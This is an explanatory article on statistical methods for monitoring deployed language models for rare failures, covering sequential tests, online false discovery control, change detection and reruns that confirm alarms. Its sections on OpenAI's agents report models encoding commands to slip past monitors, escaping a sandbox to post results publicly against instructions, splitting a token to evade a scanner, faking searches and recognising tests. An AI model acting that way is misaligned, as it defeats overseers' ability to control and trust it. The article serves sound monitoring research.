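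| Weeks of data | Flags expected in an ordinary context | Flags expected at a 0.6% rate | Needed in one planned test | Needed when checking every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 36 | 19 | 23 |

A test planned for week 4 would find a 0.6% context 65% of the time. The weekly bet finds it at least 54% of the time by week 4 and at least 79% by week 6. The weekly bet therefore delays finding such a context by a week or so, but it lets the company catch many of the worst contexts in the first week.

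A badly chosen bet costs much more. If the company bet on a rate of 2%, its money would tend to shrink in a context where the rate is 0.6%, and it would probably never raise an alarm there. The usual solution is to split the dollar among several rates. With an equal split among ten, the company always has at least a tenth of what it would have had by betting the whole dollar on any one of them. If one of the ten is 0.6%, the company typically earns back that tenfold loss in less than a week in a 0.6% context.

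The same idea produces a confidence sequence, which has one interval for each look and a stated probability, such as 95%, that all the intervals contain the true rate. Each interval contains the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out. Suppose a context has 30 flags in 5,000 conversations after ten weeks. An ordinary 95% interval for its rate runs from 0.40% to 0.86%. A confidence sequence that spreads its bets according to the Gamma(1, 1000) distribution used for shrinkage gives 0.27% to 1.14%, which is nearly twice as wide.

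### Spending an error budget

The $40,000 threshold limits the chance of even one false alarm. A company that cares more about the share of alarms that are false could use online FDR control, which, unlike BH, handles tests that arrive one after another with no known end.

The first such method was alpha-investing, which Slice Finder uses for its searches. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes the original rule from 2008. Suppose the company has a budget of 5% and risks 1% on a test, which allows a p-value cutoff of just under 1%. If the test finds nothing, the budget falls to 4%. If it makes a discovery, the company keeps the 1% and gains 5%, for a total of 10%. The budget grows after a discovery because each discovery allows more false alarms without raising their share of all discoveries.

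A later rule, LORD++, decides how much to spend on each test:

1. Choose the highest acceptable FDR and a smaller starting budget.
2. Choose a schedule of shares that shrink over time and add up to 1.
3. Spread the starting budget over the coming tests according to the schedule.
4. After the first discovery, add a reward equal to the FDR limit minus the starting budget. After each later discovery, add the full FDR limit. Spread each reward over the tests that follow, starting the schedule from the beginning.
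5. For each test, add up the amounts due from the starting budget and all past rewards. The sum is the p-value cutoff.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, illustrates a slightly stricter version with an FDR limit of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%. The first cutoff is 0.00027. A discovery on the first test raises the next cutoff to 0.00247, which then drops to 0.00057 after a failed test. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing everything at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%, while the LORD rule kept it near 1%.

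When discoveries are rare, the budget keeps shrinking, so later contexts need more flags to raise an alarm. Suppose the company in the invented example uses LORD++ with an FDR limit of 10%, a starting budget of 5% and a standard schedule. The first context it tests needs four flags for an alarm. If there are no discoveries, the last context in the first week needs eight, and by the end of the year a context needs nine. A context with a 0.6% rate has only a 0.4% chance of producing nine flags in a week. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this problem "alpha-death" and notes that it affects most anomaly detection, where real anomalies are extremely rare.

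The opposite problem is also possible. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) shows that a budget built up while discoveries are frequent can allow a burst of false ones when real problems become scarce. Nearly all the recent alarms may then be false, even though the FDR over the whole history stays within its limit. The paper addresses this by giving old decisions less and less weight.

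SAFFRON, another rule in this family, saves its budget by using none of it on tests with fairly low p-values, such as those below 0.5. In simulations of 1,000 hypotheses by Robertson and colleagues, it found more real effects than LORD++ only when more than about 5% of the hypotheses were real effects. The invented example is below that level, with 1% of contexts bad. LORD++ was substantially less powerful than BH at every simulated share of real effects, so a company that gets all 2,000 counts at once each week loses power if it tests them one by one.

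These rules also assume that p-values from different tests are independent. Recalculating a context's p-value from overlapping data every week violates that assumption. The company could instead run one anytime-valid test per context and give its result to the online rule once, when that test ends.

### Always bad, newly bad or different traffic

An alarm in week 30 can mean that the model had been misbehaving in that context all along, that a model update caused the misbehavior, or that people began using the model differently. These explanations require different ways of combining the weekly data.

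Pooling all the weeks works best for a context that was always bad. At a rate of 0.2%, a context has one flag in an average week, which no weekly test would detect. Over a year, it has about 52 flags, compared with an expected 26. A single test planned for the end of the year would then give a p-value of about 0.000005, low enough for an alarm even after a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 contexts.

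When a context turns bad later, including the earlier weeks in the count makes the change harder to detect. Suppose an update at the start of week 21 raises a context's flag rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. Four weeks later, the context typically has 22 flags in total where 12 are expected, which gives a p-value of 0.006. The last four weeks alone have 12 flags where two are expected, which gives a p-value of about 0.000001. The company should therefore record the model version, grader and system prompt used for each conversation, and start a new count whenever any of them changes.

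Changes in traffic are easy to mistake for changes in the model. Suppose that in one context, short conversations have a flag rate of 0.05% and long ones 0.55%. If a tenth of the conversations are long, the overall rate is 0.1%. If half become long, the rate triples to 0.3%, although the model behaves as before in both kinds. Recalculating the new rate with the old mix of lengths gives 0.1%, which shows that the change in mix caused the increase. Users still encounter three times as much misbehavior, so the problem may need fixing, but undoing the latest model update would not help.

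Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, make a similar distinction for medical AI that predicts diagnoses or risks. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as older patients, while concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. They propose testing for each separately, then testing whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount, and then looking for the affected subgroups. They also cite a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for monitoring after release.

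Watching the inputs alone is not enough, because a shift in inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fall in accuracy (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022). Their system, *MLDEMON*, requests more expert labels when the inputs look unusual, but still requests some when they look normal, in case the model has gotten worse.

### Finding a change at an unknown time

Some changes have no date in the company's records. For example, a supplier may alter a tool the model uses, or a new way of phrasing requests may spread among users. A single continuous bet is slow to detect such changes because, in an ordinary context, it loses about 80% of its money in a typical week. After 20 clean weeks almost nothing is left, and if misbehavior then begins in that context, the bet has to win back everything it lost.

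CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control in the 1950s, solves this by never letting past losses count against a context. In betting terms, the company tops its money up to $1 whenever a week begins with less. The usual formula works with logarithms:

score = max(0, previous score + log of this week's multiplier)

Because of these top-ups, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Its guarantee is on the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that the delay in finding a real change grows with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the average evidence each observation provides. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the delay instead of multiplying it by ten.

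Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that when many series are monitored at once, a method with a finite average run length can't also keep the FDR below 100% at every possible stopping time. If no context ever changes, every alarm is false, so a company that stops at the first one reports a list that is entirely false. They propose limiting the error relative to the expected monitoring time instead. For the 2,000 contexts, a CUSUM threshold of 104,000, the number of tests in a year, guarantees an average wait of at least a year before the first false alarm.

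They also describe a way to keep the stricter guarantee. The company starts a new bet every week, but with smaller and smaller stakes that add up to $1. The table gives approximate delays for the context that rises to 0.6% after 20 clean weeks:

| Method | Alarm threshold | Typical delay | Guarantee against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous bet | $40,000 | 15 weeks | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
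| New bets with shrinking stakes | $40,000 | 6 weeks | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
| CUSUM | $104,000 | 4 weeks | At least a year, on average, before the first |

CUSUM seems better for most monitoring, because one false alarm a year does little harm compared with a failure that goes unnoticed for an extra two weeks. The shrinking stakes also make changes harder to find the later they occur, whereas CUSUM's delay does not grow with time.

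### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have begun to test anytime-valid monitoring on language models. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a confidence sequence with prediction-powered inference in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. Each step included one human-labeled question and 15 judged only by a grader. From step 200, they added questions chosen to be too hard for the model.

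The model's average error rate since the start passed the allowed limit at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at around step 500. With the human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. A stronger grader led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with a small open model. In separate runs without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

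Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. The first 200 good steps hid the change for 80 steps, even before allowing for uncertainty. A whole-history average suits a team looking for lasting decline more than one that wants to catch a bad update. The errors were also common, whereas if misbehavior occurred in one conversation in a thousand, one human label per step would almost never catch a case.

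*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python package glide, applies the same method to a simulated assistant. The assistant has 100 conversations a week, of which people label 20. Its hallucination rate is 28%, just under the 30% limit. Calculating a new interval every week gave four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. The weekly intervals first raised an alarm in week 10, before the climb began, and the monitor did so in week 38, when the true rate had reached about 55%. That is a long delay for a monitor set to only 70% confidence, though each scenario was simulated only once.

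Simpler methods can raise alarms sooner when monitoring has a natural end. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, looked for failures within single answers and conversations. They used labeled examples to set one fixed threshold on a safety score, chosen to limit the chance that a harmless conversation would ever trigger an alarm. Neither this method nor monitors based on betting consistently caught more failures, but the fixed threshold raised alarms earlier. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a score trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset, but with a general-purpose safety model they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another.

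## How rare or weak a failure can be and still be found

A company that raises no alarms may still have a failure that is too rare or too weak to show up in its data. How much the company can conclude depends mainly on how many conversations it has graded and on the grader's recall.

### What zero flags can rule out

Suppose a share p of conversations is bad and the grader catches all of them. The chance of seeing no flags in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3. After zero flags, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about

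3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the grader misses some bad conversations, flags appear at a rate of recall × p, and the bound becomes

3 / (n × recall)

In the invented example, a context with no flags in 500 conversations could have a true rate as high as 0.6% if recall is perfect, 0.67% if recall is 90%, and 3% if it is 20%. Each bound applies to a single context. To be 95% confident about all 2,000 contexts at once, the 3 in 3/500 must be replaced with ln(2,000 / 0.05), or 10.6, which raises the bound with perfect recall to 2.1%.

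Drug regulators use the rule of three to bound the frequency of side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group, but can overstate the real frequency. With 300 patients, the bound is 1% even if the drug never causes the side effect. When a trial reports no serious harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

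Veterinary researchers face a similar problem when they have to show that a country is free of a disease. The formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss some infected animals. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal.

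Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety if a worse model would probably have produced the same result. In 500 conversations, a context with a true failure rate of 0.05% has a 78% chance of no flags, and one with twice that rate still has a 61% chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of roughly independent trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no failures cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers finds a higher rate, which may be above that threshold, but the company then has to decide how much borderline answers reveal about serious harm.

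### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking grades 99.9% of this traffic and sees each agent's full trajectory, meaning everything the agent read, did and wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI reported no cases at the highest severity level across tens of millions of trajectories, but it did find less severe misbehavior, such as agents encoding commands to get past monitors.

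If we take 10 million trajectories as a cautious figure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million with perfect recall, or 3 in 100,000 with 1% recall.

The company may also want to know how many severe cases could already have gone unnoticed. If there were k such cases, the chance that the grader missed them all is (1 − recall)^k. This chance is still above 5% for four cases if recall is 50%, for 28 cases if it is 10%, and for almost 300 cases if it is 1%. The formula does not include the total number of trajectories, so finding no cases in a larger total is no more reassuring about cases that have already happened.

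Nobody can measure recall on the most severe real cases until some have been confirmed. OpenAI's grader flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as behavior they had not reported. That is good evidence about misbehavior that people notice, but people might miss a severe case too. Planted cases can help, though they measure recall only for the kinds of sabotage that testers think of.

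The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all trajectories. A tool setup used in one trajectory in 100,000 would account for only 100 of the 10 million, so the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3% even with perfect recall.

A result of zero failures also applies only to the models tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work for long periods. The company's existing evaluations had not captured its failures. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results to a public GitHub project. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another task, the model split an authentication token in two to get it past a scanner.

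OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows whole trajectories. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were all low-severity. Such a replay gives some evidence of recall on real failures, but only on kinds the company already knows about.

### How many flags a rare context supplies

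The expected number of flags from a failure is

conversations graded × context's share of traffic × misbehavior rate × recall

This table shows the result for one million graded conversations and perfect recall, without false flags:

| Context's share of traffic | Conversations | Flags at a 0.6% rate | Flags at a 2% rate | Flags at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 60 | 200 | 2,000 |
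| 1 in 2,000 (the invented example) | 500 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.6 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

A context that accounts for one in 100,000 conversations has only ten in a million, so even a 20% flag rate produces just two flags on average. Two flags in ten conversations would look alarming in a context chosen in advance. But if the company divides all its traffic into contexts this small, it has 100,000 of them, and four or five would get two or more flags from the 0.1% background rate alone. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires three flags, and the bad context has a 32% chance of getting that many.

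Grading four million conversations would solve this problem. The context would then have eight flags on average and a 97% chance of reaching the new threshold of four. If the context's rate were 2% instead, the company would need 40 million conversations to get the same eight flags. But ordinary contexts would also have more background flags, so the threshold would rise to seven and the chance of an alarm would be only 69%.

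*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that leads to an unsafe answer one time in a million. Sampling ten answers per prompt would almost certainly miss it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer would take about three million attempts.

### The detection boundary

Several weak failures may be detectable together even if none stands out. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied when this is possible. In their basic model, each of n tests gives a normally distributed result with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for ordinary tests and μ for a small share ε of unusual ones. Two parameters describe the problem:

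ε = n^(−β)

μ = √(2r × ln n)

The sparsity parameter β is larger when unusual tests are rarer, and the strength parameter r is larger when their effects are stronger. Reliable detection is possible, as n grows without limit, only if r is above the detection boundary:

- β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Below the boundary, no test does much better than guessing, because the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss add up to nearly 100%.

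If ten of 2,000 contexts are bad, ε is 0.005 and β is about 0.70. That puts the boundary at r = 0.20, or a μ of about 1.7 standard deviations.

This is the strength needed to learn that *something* is wrong. Finding out which contexts are bad takes more, as Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, explain. Most of the bad contexts can be identified only if r is greater than β, and all of them, without mistakes, only if r is greater than (1 + √(1 − β))². The table converts these limits into flag rates for contexts with 100,000 conversations each, where the background rate predicts 100 flags with a standard deviation of 10:

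| Goal | Strength needed, in standard deviations | Flag rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some contexts are bad | 1.7 | 0.117% |
| Locate most of them | 3.3 | 0.133% |
| Locate all of them without mistakes | 6.0 | 0.160% |

Between the first two limits, a company could know that a new model behaved worse in some contexts but be unable to identify most of them. That might be enough to justify delaying a release or paying for more grading, but not enough to fix the failure.

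Real failures vary in strength. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the theory to such cases and to data that are not normally distributed. If the strengths vary in a fixed pattern around a common scale, the strongest failures determine where the boundary lies. A few severe contexts can therefore make a problem detectable even if most bad contexts are mild.

### Higher criticism

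Donoho and Jin prove that a method called higher criticism reaches this boundary without knowing how many effects there are or how strong they are. The idea comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels:

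1. Calculate a p-value for each of the N contexts and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. For the i-th smallest p-value, p, subtract the number of contexts expected to have a p-value that low by chance, N × p, from the actual number, i.
3. Divide the difference by √(N × p × (1 − p)), its typical size by chance.
4. Take the highest of these scores, usually leaving out p-values below 1/N and the larger half of the list.
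5. Raise a general alarm if the highest score is above a critical value found by simulation.

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports a 5% critical value of about 3.2 for 1,000 to 5,000 tests when the higher criticism score restricts very small p-values. Without that restriction, the critical value is about 4.8, because a single tiny p-value can produce a very large score.

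In the invented example, each possible number of flags gives one p-value, so there are only four scores to compare. The last column shows what would happen if the ten 2% contexts were ordinary:

| Flags in a context | Contexts expected if all are ordinary | Average number in the example | Score | Score with only the 0.6% contexts bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 787 | 799 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 or more | 180 | 197 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
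| 3 or more | 28.8 | 44.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 or more | 3.5 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

The score of 7.2 leaves little doubt that something is wrong, but the 2% contexts were easy to find anyway. The ten 0.6% contexts in the last column are harder to find. With these whole-number counts, a critical value of about 2.4 gives higher criticism a false alarm rate of roughly 5%, and it then detects the ten contexts a little less than half the time. The Bonferroni rule, which requires six flags, raises at least one alarm about 60% of the time. It does better because most of the evidence is in the few contexts with five or more flags, and higher criticism leaves those out because their p-values are below 1/2,000.

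Even in theory, higher criticism has almost no advantage here. Donoho and Jin show that Bonferroni and procedures that control the false discovery rate share a slightly higher boundary. For ten bad contexts in 2,000, it is 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.73 for higher criticism. The gap is wider when bad contexts are more numerous and weaker. With about 45 bad contexts, the Bonferroni boundary is 1.1, while the higher criticism boundary approaches zero.

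Higher criticism is also sensitive to small errors in the background rate. Suppose all 2,000 contexts are ordinary, but their flag rate is 0.11% instead of the assumed 0.10%. The score for contexts with at least one flag then averages 2.7, more than the ten 0.6% contexts produce. A slightly stricter grader could therefore cause a general alarm, which wouldn't show reviewers which contexts' flags to check. Real data can depart from the assumptions in other ways. In leukemia data on 3,571 genes, Donoho and Jin got a p-value of about 0.00005 from the standard normal model but 0.01 from shuffled data.

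### Why the boundary fits small counts badly

The detection boundary describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, and convergence to that limit can be very slow. Donoho and Jin calculated an example in which detection should eventually succeed, but with ten billion tests the expected score was 2.29, still below the approximate critical value of 2.50.

Assuming a normal distribution also makes these failures look easier to find than they are. A context with a 0.6% flag rate has 2.5 more flags than the 0.5 expected, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations. The BH procedure finds about two of the ten such contexts, whereas the Gaussian formula predicts that it would find most of them.

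Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, worked out what changes for counts. If the expected counts are much larger than ln n, the Gaussian boundary still holds. For 2,000 contexts, ln n is 7.6, and at a background rate of 0.1% it takes 7,600 conversations per context just to equal that. If the expected counts are much smaller than ln n, a different boundary applies when bad contexts are sparse. Let λ be the expected count in an ordinary context. Detection is then possible if the expected count in a bad context is above

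λ^(1 − β) × (ln n)^β

and impossible if it is below. In this range, Bonferroni is enough to reach the boundary.

The impossibility proof assumes λ is at least 1, so it doesn't cover the 0.5 in the invented example. With 1,000 conversations per context, λ would be 1 and the boundary for ten bad contexts would be about 4.1 flags, compared with 2.7 under the Gaussian formula. This boundary is not sharp with only 2,000 contexts. If the ten bad contexts averaged 4.1 flags, a Bonferroni test would still raise an alarm almost half the time.

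*Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020) also finds separate boundaries for high and low counts. Its method compares two sets of counts, so a company could use it to compare each context's flags before and after a model update. But for contexts with less than one expected flag, calculating the power directly from Poisson probabilities, as in the examples above, is more reliable than using any of these boundaries.

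### Which limits a company can change

Collecting more data works well for finding severe failures in small contexts, as the 20% example showed, but finding weak ones requires much more of it. For an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2% flag rate in one of 2,000 contexts, with a Bonferroni correction, the company needs roughly 33,000 conversations from that context. For a rate of 0.15%, it needs about 115,000. Small evaluations, such as the JANUS audits, can reveal only large differences.

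Reducing false flags can remove much of the need for more conversations. Suppose all the background flags in the invented example are grader errors, and a better grader avoids nine in ten of them without losing recall. A Bonferroni alarm then requires three flags instead of six, and the chance of finding a particular 0.6% context rises from 8% to 47%. With the old grader, the company would need about 1,400 conversations per context to do as well. The number of flags from real failures is proportional to recall, so raising recall from 50% to 100% doubles it. If recall is close to zero for some kind of failure, improving it matters more than collecting more data.

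Better context boundaries group the flags from a failure together and exclude unrelated conversations, but they can't add evidence. If a failure has occurred in three conversations, there can be at most three true flags, however the traffic is divided.

The amount of traffic limits what any analysis can find. If a context gets ten conversations a week and the company replaces the model after three months, there will be only about 130 conversations to grade. Even if none is flagged and recall is perfect, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. To learn more about that model in that context, the company would have to generate more conversations itself.

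## Rerunning the model to confirm alarms and estimate rarer failures

A company that monitors a language model can rerun it on the same prompts, as many times as its budget allows, to find out whether a failure recurs. A drug regulator that sees five cases of liver injury can't do this, because it can't give the same patients the drug again. Reruns also give the company more data on contexts with few requests, without waiting for users to send more.

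### Confirming alarms in two stages

In the invented example, the three-flag threshold raised about 44 alarms, 28 of them false. The company can treat the contexts that raised alarms as a shortlist. The model then generates 2,000 fresh replies for each context, four to each of the 500 prompts, and the same grader checks them. If every reply in a context is equally likely to get a flag, an ordinary context will average two flags, a 0.6% context 12 and a 2% context 40.

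The fresh replies had no influence on which contexts made the shortlist, so they work like a holdout set, and the company has to correct for only 44 tests. A Bonferroni correction at 5% then requires eight flags in 2,000 replies. The table compares this design with three others, all at the same 5% limit:

| Contexts the company reruns | Fresh replies | 2% contexts found | 0.6% contexts found | False alarms |
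|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (six flags in the original 500) | 0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Those with three or more flags | 88,000 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| Those with two or more flags | 390,000 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 0.04 |
| All 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 0.02 |

With 88,000 replies, less than a tenth of the original million, the company finds about six times as many of the weak failures. It still misses nearly half of them, mostly because four of the ten 0.6% contexts never reach three flags in the first stage. A two-flag threshold lets through more of them, but also about 180 ordinary contexts. Rerunning every context takes about ten times as many replies and finds slightly fewer weak failures, because a correction for 2,000 tests requires 11 flags in the fresh replies.

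Fresh replies also remove most of the winner's curse. Contexts with a true rate of 0.6% that make the shortlist average 0.83% in the original data but 0.6% in the reruns. The company can run the previous model on the same prompts too. If only the new model misbehaves, a change in traffic can't explain the difference.

### Errors that reruns leave in place

Sampling more replies reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the grader's bias. The crime fiction context, where the grader has a 1% false positive rate, would pass the second stage almost every time, so somebody still has to read the flagged replies.

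Chance also affects which prompts a context receives. The table assumes that all prompts in a context are equally risky, but suppose that in ordinary contexts one prompt in 1,000 is flagged every time and the rest never are. An ordinary context that received three such prompts would have three flags at first and 12 in the reruns, the same as the average for a 0.6% context. The reruns would correctly show that these 500 prompts cause trouble, but a different 500 from the same context probably wouldn't cause any.

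Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem:

effective number of replies = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, 2,000 replies to 500 prompts carry as much information as 800 independent replies, while 2,000 replies to 20 prompts carry only as much as 40. A company should therefore add new prompts from the context where it can, and otherwise reword the ones it has.

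Even an ordinary rewording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the riskiest rewording.

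Finally, a rerun may differ from the original conversation in ways that affect the model's behavior. A coding agent that misbehaved after a server failed may behave well if the server works during the rerun. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from OpenAI, which reruns old conversations to predict how a new model will behave.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

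1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use a fixed grader to measure how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare.

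The researchers tested the method on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

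The comparison baseline was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covered nine of the disallowed-content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

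The forecasts of actual rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as deployment simulation. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would do better. It did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which favors a forecast of no change. Deployment simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

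The comparison with Challenging Prompts is also less firm than the 92% suggests. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison data. The p-value for beating the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the new ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They say the last figure should not count as confirmation.

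### Calculator hacking

The study's best success and worst failure both involve what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during these releases. Their automated search later found the behavior in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so the method could have revealed the problem before release.

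For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 11, so assuming no change between the models would have underestimated the real rate by a factor of only about three.

To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any remaining gap from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the large errors. Without its effect, the biggest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly blame software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

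The same test would help confirm alarms. If a company reruns the current model on ordinary traffic and gets a different flag rate from the one it recorded, it should fix its reruns before using them to dismiss an alarm.

### Making tools realistic

Coding agents are harder to rerun because their behavior depends on files, servers and other things outside the conversation. Restoring all of these is often impossible, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

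Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools the original session, a copy of the code from the session's date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the third model picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

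The original session is useful partly because it records failures, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so reruns in which every tool works could fail to reproduce the conditions that caused an alarm.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and a rerun would then wrongly clear a bad context. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked the model to judge whether a conversation was a test, and they searched its written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for any thoughts about oversight:

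| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.84% to 76% |

The model often recognized traditional tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Real conversations contain few such clues, which is a strong reason to rerun the actual prompts behind an alarm instead of writing similar ones.

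Two of these measures work only if the model writes down its reasoning, and that has become less dependable. OpenAI reports in the system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, that monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehavior in Astra but more awareness of being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Apollo therefore concluded its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

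### How rare a failure the simulation can find

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They conclude with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies (0.00286%). A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the total risk of missing one is 5%.

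The conclusion depends on the assumption that the search detects any behavior that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is calculator hacking, which was relatively common. If the search detected only behaviors that appeared at least 100 times, the limit would be about 0.018%, more than six times as high.

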